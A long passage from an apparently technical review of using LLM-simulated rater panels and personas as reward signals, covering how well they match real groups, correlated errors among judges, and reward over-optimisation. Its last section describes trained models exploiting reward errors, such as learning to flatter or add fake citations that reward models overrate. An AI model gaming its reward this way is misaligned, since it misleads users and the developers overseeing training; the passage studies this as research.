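A simulated panel can match a real group in some of these respects but not others: the group's average judgement, the spread of opinion within it, its differences from other groups, and the judgement of each person in it.

Suppose half of a group rates an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. A simulation in which everyone gives a 3 has the right average but is wrong about every person. A simulation that assigns equal numbers of 1s and 5s at random has the right average and spread but is right about only about half of the people. A simulation that scores every group one point too high gets every average wrong but the differences between groups right.

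The aggregation rule determines which kind of accuracy matters most. If the reward is the panel's mean score, errors about individuals don't matter if they cancel out. A worst-group rule or a bridging score requires accurate differences between groups, and a reward based on a low percentile of the panel's scores requires an accurate spread.

The panel's demographic make-up is easier to get right than any of these. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million fictional Koreans, released by Nvidia, with official figures on sex, age group and province. The share of every subgroup defined by those attributes was within 1.81 percentage points of the population register for April 2026, and within 0.56 points of the 2024 census of Korean nationals. But a panel with the right number of elderly women from Busan can still misrepresent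 their opinions.

Most of the evidence on how closely simulated raters match real groups comes from surveys and ratings of comments, tweets and emails. Judgements of chatbot answers come mainly from *PRISM-X* and tests of reward models.

### Average ratings

Some of the most favourable results come from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In total, 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a product from 1 to 5, with 150–400 people per product. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as these people, giving the models their demographic details and a slide describing the product.

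When the models had to give a number, they usually answered 3, while most real people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore let the models reply in their own words. Software compared each reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and assigned more probability to ratings whose statements were closer to the reply. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" might become mostly a 4 with some chance of a 5. With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between the distributions of simulated and real ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

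The study's best-known result is that the simulation reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. To calculate this, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's participants into two random halves and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average correlation between real and simulated product averages}}{\text{average correlation between the two real halves}}$$

If the two halves correlated at 0.6, for example, a simulation that correlated with one of them at 0.54 would score 90%. The score therefore measures how well the simulation orders products by average appeal, not the share of people it predicted correctly.

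A simulation can also score above 100%, because sampling noise affects both human halves but a simulation can be nearly free of it. In the example, a noise-free simulation that gave every product's true average would correlate with a human half at 0.77 and score 129%.

Still, these products were hard to rank because their average ratings were all close to 4. A conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the other half, so the language models were getting useful information from the product descriptions. The result may not hold for other surveys, because Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. They also suspect that the models' training data included many online discussions of such products. The simulation reproduced real differences by age and income fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce those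 by gender, region or ethnicity.

The same study shows that a simulation can match the spread of ratings without ranking the products correctly. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt, the similarity of the distributions was 0.91, but the reliability score fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers liked nearly everything, as real consumers do, but barely distinguished between products. Asking for a number directly gave a reliability score of about 80% but very unrealistic distributions.

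The evidence on chatbot answers is also favourable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues estimated the overall popularity of four models from participants' rankings, and again from rankings by GPT-4o playing those participants. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations and at 0.99 when it read the participants' conversations. Four models are very few for a correlation, and in the second case GPT-4o swapped the top two, but its rankings would still have given a developer a good rough idea of which models people liked.

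### The spread of opinion within a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked 3,200 Americans from 16 demographic groups open questions on topics such as immigration and what life is like for people of their identity. They then told four language models to answer from the perspective of each group, and collected 100 answers per group and question. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure of diversity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

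Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this flattening. For instance, the answers models gave as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants also pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same pronouns, and one participant used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not solve the problem. When the temperature was high enough for GPT-4's word choice to be as varied as people's, its answers were nonsense and still less varied in meaning.

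The researchers blame training that rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation seems incomplete, because the usual training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. All four models had also gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and this may have narrowed their answers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* provides some support for this. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one rating) to 1 (equal probability on every rating), predictions averaged 0.92 for models without instruction tuning and 0.27 for tuned models.

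The models in the flattening study date from 2023, but Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with the newer GPT-4o. The users it simulated varied much less than the real participants, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. The simulated users favoured topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When GPT-4 answered as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. This problem did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rephrased something positively. Rating a chatbot's answer is closer to those tasks, so flattening is probably the greater concern for a panel. If only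 60% of a group likes an answer, a flattened simulation might predict that nearly everyone does.

### Measuring the distance to a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested simulated raters on whole distributions of opinion, using 43,402 judgements by 971 people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails on a five-point scale. The study gave 23 open-weight models the same texts, with and without a demographic profile, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each rating. The profiles gave either one attribute, such as "You are White", or two combined.

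Average ratings can hide differences between groups. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies. Both groups had the same average, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while the women disagreed strongly with one another.

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
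| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The study measures similarity by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's total probability for the first k ratings, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that chose one of those ratings. For the men and women in the example, the running totals differ by 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so their similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they lie entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

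Without a profile, Llama's similarity is 0.76 to the men and 0.64 to the women. With the matching profile, it rises to 0.91 for the men but only to 0.67 for the women. With the women's profile, the model predicts with near certainty that the comment isn't offensive, so its answers don't reflect the women's disagreement.

### Which groups a demographic prompt helps

When given no profile, the models were generally closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closest to people with a college degree. They were about equally close to men and women. The average gap in closeness between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for base models.

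The size of these gaps is unreliable because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. If two groups are each evenly split between two neighbouring ratings and a model predicts that split exactly, its similarity is 1 to a group with many annotators but only 0.875 to a group with one, because one person has to pick a single rating. When the researchers kept just one random annotator per group for each text, the gaps shrank and a few of the base models' gaps reversed, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White annotators.

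The models' closer match to college-educated annotators is less consistent. On ratings of offensiveness, nine of the 12 tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on four datasets of potentially harmful posts and also found that models were consistently further from some demographic groups than from others. When models chose a label that no human annotator had given, the larger of the four were more confident in it than the smaller ones, so a model's confidence would be a poor way to spot such mistakes.

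Demographic profiles are meant to make simulated raters more like the groups they name. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, profiles had almost no effect on instruction-tuned models on average, but the effect varied by group. The models' ratings became more similar to those of White people, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and less similar to those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The researchers describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, although the loss for graduates doesn't fit that well.

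The losses were largest for offensiveness, where naming a Black annotator lowered similarity by 0.074 and naming a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. The next table shows how each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall average, and how far naming the group shifted the tuned models' ratings. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group named | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
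|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, but the models predicted that they would be more easily offended. Black annotators gave higher ratings, but the models overstated the difference by about half.

The prompt moved the tuned models' ratings in the right direction for Black annotators but made them less similar to those annotators' real ratings, probably because the models already rated comments as too offensive and the prompt raised those ratings further. For politeness, the models' ratings started too low. Most profiles raised them and improved the match, but only five of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group really differed. A prompt can therefore improve the match to a group's ratings by correcting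 a general bias, without capturing how the group differs from others.

### The evidence on instruction tuning

Eleven of the models were available both with and without instruction tuning. In the base versions, naming any of the gender, race or education groups increased similarity to that group. The losses in similarity for Black people, Asian people, women and graduates appeared only in the tuned versions.

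To test whether the base models improved only because their predictions were so spread out to begin with, the researchers checked how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on spread. The base models' average gain was larger on this measure, 0.032 instead of 0.014. The contrast between tuned and base models also remained when the researchers changed the prompt to an interview in which annotators describe themselves. With that prompt, the average effect was negative for all 16 groups for tuned models and positive for all 16 for base models.

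This is good evidence that something in the later training causes the losses, but it doesn't identify which part. Instruction-tuned models often go through several kinds of training, and in this test they also received their prompts in a different format from the base models.

Returning to base models would probably make a panel worse. Even without a profile, the tuned models were closer to people's ratings than the base models by 0.077 on average, far more than the base models gained from profiles. Larger tuned models were also closer to people's ratings in general, but across all 23 models, size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped.

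### Differences between groups

A panel could get the distribution of ratings wrong and still correctly predict which of two groups likes an answer more. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested this in *Necessary for What?*, using survey answers from 1,000 people in a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and 1,513 people in the American sample of an international survey on national identity. A model received eight of each person's answers and predicted the others, with or without that person's 15-field demographic record.

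The researchers then checked 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew survey, each at least five percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. They counted a difference as reproduced if the simulated answers showed a clear difference in the same direction, reversed if they showed a clear difference in the opposite direction, and missed if they showed no clear difference.

Without demographic records, the typical open-weight model reproduced 22.6% of the differences between real groups. With the records, it reproduced 41.8% and missed 55%. About one in nine of the differences that appeared in the simulated answers was reversed. The simulated differences were also too small, typically about a fifth of their real size.

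To find out whether better predictions were possible, Wang, Shan and Ku fitted a simple statistical model to other people's answers to each question. Given the same information about each person as the language models, it missed only 19% of the differences. The language models therefore made poor use of the information they had. However, the statistical model had the advantage of real answers to each question, which aren't available for a new question.

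The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that narrowing economic inequality shouldn't be a government priority, but seven of the 11 open-weight models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say this. A preference between chatbot answers is probably more like an attitude than a fact about someone's savings, so the 22% figure seems more relevant to a rater panel.

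Wang, Shan and Ku also gave the models each person's real answers together with a randomly chosen stranger's demographic record. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than people earning $30,000–50,000. In the models' predictions, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped people by the income in the prompt, but two points when they grouped them by real income. The models relied on the stated income and mostly ignored what the person's other answers suggested.

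This weakens a common test of simulated respondents, which checks whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass much of that test by associating answers with group labels. A developer could check a rater panel for this by swapping the raters' profiles while keeping their past judgements, then seeing whether the predictions follow the profiles or the judgements.

The population estimates were poor too. Without demographic records, a typical model's answer distribution would need 22–51% of its probability moved to match the real sample, compared with about 2% for the statistical model. Adding the records reduced this by less than one percentage point. These results don't contradict the Colgate study, which mainly tested how products ranked. Training also depends more on how answers rank than on their absolute scores, so distributions this inaccurate could still give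 a useful reward if the errors were similar for every answer.

In each of five model families, the larger version reproduced 6–18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. Even the best models, including three commercial ones, reproduced only about 60%.

### Predicting one person's judgement

In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual rankings than overall popularity. It picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's four conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in 69% of trials.

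Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 trials, enough that many individual errors could cancel out. Like the participants, GPT-4o generally favored longer, more specific and more flattering replies, which probably helped it get the overall order right. But its individual predictions are too weak for a developer to infer what a particular user wants.

A rater's past judgements help predict their ratings much more than demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets with 2,614 annotators. The datasets include the three tasks that *LLM-as-a-Demographic* later used. One version of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that let the model learn that annotator's habits from earlier ratings.

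For new texts rated by annotators seen in training, demographics improved the predictions, but annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made little difference. The models with ID numbers were also better at predicting how opinion would divide on contested texts. For annotators the models had never seen, neither demographics nor ID numbers gave a meaningful improvement over the text alone. ID numbers couldn't have helped there, but demographics should have if the models had learned how groups differ.

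To explain this, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the first group. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 60–64 with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her, so the model can learn her personal habits from it. The same effect might explain some of the benefit that Gordon and colleagues got from demographic groups in jury learning.

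Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study that conflicts with theirs, in which demographics improved predictions while ID numbers made them worse. Their own datasets contain only American annotators and four demographic attributes. But their results fit those for SynthesizeMe, where a few real choices also helped a strong judge more than a description of the user did. Together, these results support using fitted rater models in a panel wherever real judgements are available, and collecting at least a few judgements from each new person.

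Even models built for individual users make many mistakes. For comparison, an ordinary reward model trained on pooled PRISM ratings in *PEBS* (2026) predicted 64% of choices by users it had not seen. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons per user. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model, which suggests that 20 comparisons are too few to train a separate model for each person. LoRe, which shares most of its reward model between users, reached 71% on PRISM with about four comparisons per new user. These tests used different users and pairs, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

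| Test | Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, in *PEBS* | One reward model for everyone | 64% |
| PRISM, in *EXACT* | A separate reward model per user | 50–59% |
| PRISM, in the LoRe study | Shared functions with personal weights | 71% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best general judge, no user profile | 72–76% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation | 49–68% |

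These scores look less poor when compared with people's own consistency. In *PRISM-X*, participants' ratings agreed with their own rankings on the order of about 79% of model pairs. A simulated rater can't be expected to agree with people much more often than they agree with themselves, although whole conversations may be harder or easier to compare than single answers.

Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* are higher partly because of how its answers were made. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the user's personal criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters found both answers good but rated the ones that followed the criteria as more helpful, averaging 4.9–5.0 out of 5 compared with 4.3–4.6. A judge could therefore do better than chance by choosing the generally better answer. The best judge was Gemini-3-Flash, which may have had an advantage because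 it wrote the answers.

Adding a user's history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Results improved when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. When an LLM judge received the user's actual criteria, it agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs. On this benchmark, at least, working out what a person wants is harder than recognising an answer that provides it.

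## Why a large panel can hold few independent opinions

Averaging a panel's scores reduces the errors that raters make independently but not the ones they share. Most of the evidence on how much raters' errors overlap comes from studies of LLM judges and simulated survey respondents, though a few studies test personas directly.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k raters have random errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of φ. A φ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same error. The variance of the panel's average error is then

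$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1+(k-1)\varphi\big)$$

With n independent raters, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent raters whose average would be equally reliable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

| Correlation of errors | Nine raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
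| 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/φ independent votes, where φ is the correlation between raters. At a correlation of 0.391, going from nine raters to 100 makes the panel about 11 times as expensive and adds a third of an independent vote. In the earlier example, with a shared bias of 5 points and random errors of 20 points, 100 independent raters had a typical error of 5.4 points. If their random errors had this correlation, the typical error would be 13.6 points.

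### Nine judges worth about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

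If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they all go wrong on the same items, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Kohli simulated independent voting using each judge's real error rates, accounting for differences in item difficulty, and compared the results with the panel's actual accuracy.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent votes |
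|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on the main set and beat it on the other three. But Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge, and a developer may not have them.

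All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If the judges had voted independently, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, so agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

Kohli also tried better ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight or estimating each judge's typical mistakes. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Another method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on chatbot answers but did worse than a simple majority on the explanation task.

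Using models from different companies didn't make the judges much more independent. The average correlation between judges was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations working on product data for online shops. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Model family also made a larger difference there, with correlations of 0.53 between judges in the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

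Models also make correlated errors when they estimate quantities instead of choosing labels. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of any two small models correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers.

### The comparison with people

Kohli estimated that ten human raters would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task, about twice as many as the judges. The estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the 100 human labels for each item, so it describes a new random group of raters each time. A pool of raters with similar backgrounds might provide fewer independent votes.

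In another way, the estimate is too low. With enough people, the vote would always reproduce the majority label, because people's answers define that label. Yet the formula would cap a human panel at about 6 to 12 independent votes, because it counts many people's dissent on the same ambiguous items as shared error. The comparison is good evidence that ambiguous items alone don't explain why the judges' errors are so similar, but it doesn't measure how many independent votes any particular rater pool provides.

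### Similar answers and contested ratings

Different models also write similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

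Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored 0.1–0.2 for similarity in meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71–0.82, so switching models added little variety.

Models that write alike may still judge differently, so Jiang and colleagues also tested how models rate answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The scores correlated less with human ratings when people disagreed strongly or when the answers were about equally good.

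Part of that drop is statistical. When answers have nearly the same average rating, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so even a perfect judge would show a lower correlation. But the result matters for training, because GRPO will often compare answers of similar quality.

### Disagreement and error in a persona panel

Kohli's study tested judges on tasks with one correct label and didn't test persona prompts. Raters in a persona panel are supposed to disagree, but that doesn't make their errors independent.

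Suppose Ana would give a flattering answer 4 out of 5 and Ben would give it 2. The panel predicts 5 and 3 because the model behind both simulated raters overestimates how much people like flattery. The simulated raters disagree as much as the real ones, but both predictions are one point too high, so averaging them won't remove the error. For a persona panel, φ should therefore be the correlation between errors in predicting each person's own judgement.

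The extreme case is a single model asked the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Padmakumar and colleagues' ten synthetic judgements all came from one Llama model, so they may have been equivalent to a similarly small number.

### Personas on the same model

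*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) directly measured the correlation between 31 personas, including a feminist literary critic, a taxi driver and a 16th-century pirate. Each persona, run on three different models, decided which of two stories was more like a third, for 200 sets of stories. The effective votes in the table were calculated by applying the formula to the paper's reported correlations.

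| Model | Correlation of errors | Effective votes from 31 personas | Accuracy of one persona | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.37–0.41 | 2.4–2.6 | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52–0.62 | 1.6–1.9 | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.21–0.24 | 3.8–4.2 | 57.0% | 60.8% |

Voting helped on every model, but 31 personas were worth only two to four independent votes. The relatively low correlation among personas on gpt-oss-20b probably reflects randomness more than different points of view. On that model, the same persona run ten times gave its most common answer only 72% of the time, compared with 92% on Gemma. Voting reduces random errors, but asking a single persona several times would too.

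In each row, personas with a professional approach to texts have a lower correlation than everyday characters, so more distinctive personas may help a little. Combining the votes of all 31 personas on all three models raised accuracy to 75.8%, slightly above the best single-model result.

The personas agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the personas scored 0.73 on Qwen, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.33 for the annotators. However, this study allowed only one correct answer per item, so a persona with a reasonable but unusual reading counted as wrong.

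Detailed profiles may not solve the problem. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate individual education experts using their own writing and doctoral dissertations. It reports that these personas produced little variation in how the models labelled tutors' remarks, and that labels varied much more between providers than between models from the same provider.

### Errors measured against real groups

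In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) compared each persona with the real demographic group it represented, so they did not have to assume a single correct answer. They used 15 rounds of Pew surveys and eight models.

For each question, they treated a persona's errors across the answer options as a direction. They then compared the direction for a persona with two characteristics, such as a Black Republican, with the direction for a persona defined by an unrelated characteristic. The typical cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Using 0.84 as a rough value for φ, even an unlimited number of personas would be worth only about 1.2 independent votes.

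Adding characteristics to a persona added less variety than it should have. In real groups, the effects of two characteristics roughly add up. But in 78% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, one characteristic alone explained a two-characteristic persona's errors better than both together. That share would have been about 40% if the model had combined the two, and 84% if it had used only one. The other seven models gave similar results. A panel with a separate persona for every combination of race, religion and party therefore contains fewer distinct raters than it appears to.

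Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured simulations in units of real people in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*. A simulation is worth 20 people if its estimates of how opinion divides are as accurate, on average, as estimates from asking 20 randomly chosen people. Kohli's unit is the judge, so the two measures are not in the same units.

On 961 survey questions, the best of 16 models was as accurate as a sample of 23 people, and all 16 combined were as accurate as a sample of 25. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have matched a sample of 207. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

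Bang and colleagues also tested panels of 16 personas on three of the models. The panels were worth 22.0, 16.0 and 7.5 people, compared with 23.2, 20.3 and 7.0 when the same models estimated the percentages directly. Simulating individuals gave no consistent benefit, at least for estimating how opinion was divided overall.

The same pattern appeared for chatbot answers. Twelve models predicted how annotators would divide between four answers to each of 130 prompts from Community Alignment. The best model was as accurate as asking 14.3 annotators, and all 12 together were as accurate as asking 15.8. If opinion divides 60–40, asking 14 people gives a typical error of about 13 percentage points, which could easily reverse the order of two similarly popular answers.

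### When shared errors cancel

Some shared errors cancel out when a developer compares groups. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same for every country. The part common to all countries therefore cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries, and the average error fell from 20 percentage points to 17.

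A panel may estimate the gap between two groups more accurately than it estimates either group's opinion, because errors shared by both groups cancel. But training compares answers, and an error that makes one answer look better to every group doesn't cancel. It can also inflate a bridging score, because predicted approval from two opposing camps may be the same model's mistake counted twice.

Fitted rater models can share errors too. In LoRe, every rater's score is a weighted sum of the same few functions. Suppose Ana's weight on the function for detail is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.3. If that function scores an answer one point too high, Ana's predicted score rises by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.3. With six functions, their errors can vary in at most six independent ways, however many raters the panel has. Errors in the raters' personal weights are more likely to cancel, because the weights come from different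 people's choices.

None of these studies measured how strongly errors correlate when personas or fitted models predict individual people's choices between chatbot answers. Measuring this would require several people's judgements of the same answers, which Community Alignment provides.

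## Whether a higher panel score means real people are better served

Errors shared by all of a panel's raters are most dangerous in training, because the model is rewarded for writing answers that the panel overrates. Most research on this problem concerns reward models, simulated users and automatic graders, so it applies to rater panels only indirectly.

### How quality falls while the reward rises

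Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward still means a better answer. Reward and quality usually rise together at first. Later the reward keeps rising, but quality levels off and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Instead of paying for endless human ratings, they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as true quality. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices, optimised language models for the smaller models' scores, and tracked true quality along the way. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in quality followed these curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning (RL):

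$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both differ between the two methods and between reward models.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Picking the best of 16 drafts improves quality by 0.99, and picking the best of 100 improves it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 drafts and falls to 1.02 with a million. Few developers would generate as many as 1,400 drafts, so in this example selection would usually stop before quality starts to fall.

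Reinforcement learning can go much further. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, but the peak can't be identified from the reward. The gain falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at 55.

In these experiments, larger reward models fitted to more data allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty mainly limited how far optimization went, much as stopping early would, and did not raise the peak.

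A higher score can also mean worse results for people when the reward model is trained on real people's ratings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people liked summaries less once training had pushed the reward model's score too high. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods.

### Why averaging reward models only helps so much

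A common remedy is a reward ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a different fault, such as fake citations or long lists, by 10 points, and all five also overrate flattery by 10 points. Each of these faults, including flattery, actually makes an answer 3 points worse.

| Fault added to an answer | Score from a model that overrates it | Average of five | Lowest of five |
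|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations, overrated by one model | +7 | −1 | −3 |
| Flattery, overrated by all five | +7 | +7 | +7 |

With averaging, fake citations lower the reward, but flattery raises it as much as before. The trained model has fewer dishonest ways to raise its reward, so it may take longer to find one that works. Once it starts to flatter, quality falls just as it would with a single reward model. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help, because no model in the ensemble penalizes flattery.

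Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got good results by using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

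Personas that run on the same model share all of its training, and a panel of them is often only as informative as a few independent raters. Averaging their scores will therefore probably help less than averaging scores from separately trained reward models.

Penalising disagreement is also harder to justify for a panel than for a reward ensemble. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong. Simulated raters represent people with different tastes, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A penalty for disagreement would lower the score of an answer that half the population loves, and it would miss a mistake that all the personas share.

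### Assistants trained with different simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests how much the quality of a user simulator matters to real people. Suh and colleagues trained several copies of an assistant, changing only the simulator, and then had people compare the results. The simulators wrote the users' messages, but two LLM judges supplied the reward, so the experiment provides less evidence about simulated people as raters than as conversation partners.

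Each conversation had a goal, such as rewriting a text concisely. The simulator knew the goal, but the assistant had to work it out from up to five user messages. The judges read the goal and the whole conversation and scored it from 0 to 10. Their average score became the reward.

All the main simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the basic version, the researchers told the model to role-play a user. Another version began with real opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models. A third used personas that described how to behave, such as impatiently. For the fitted version, the researchers trained the model to imitate the users in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

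In the human test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five rounds, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people noticed no overall improvement. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play.

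The training reward would not have revealed this difference. The next table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100, when each assistant talked to different simulators.

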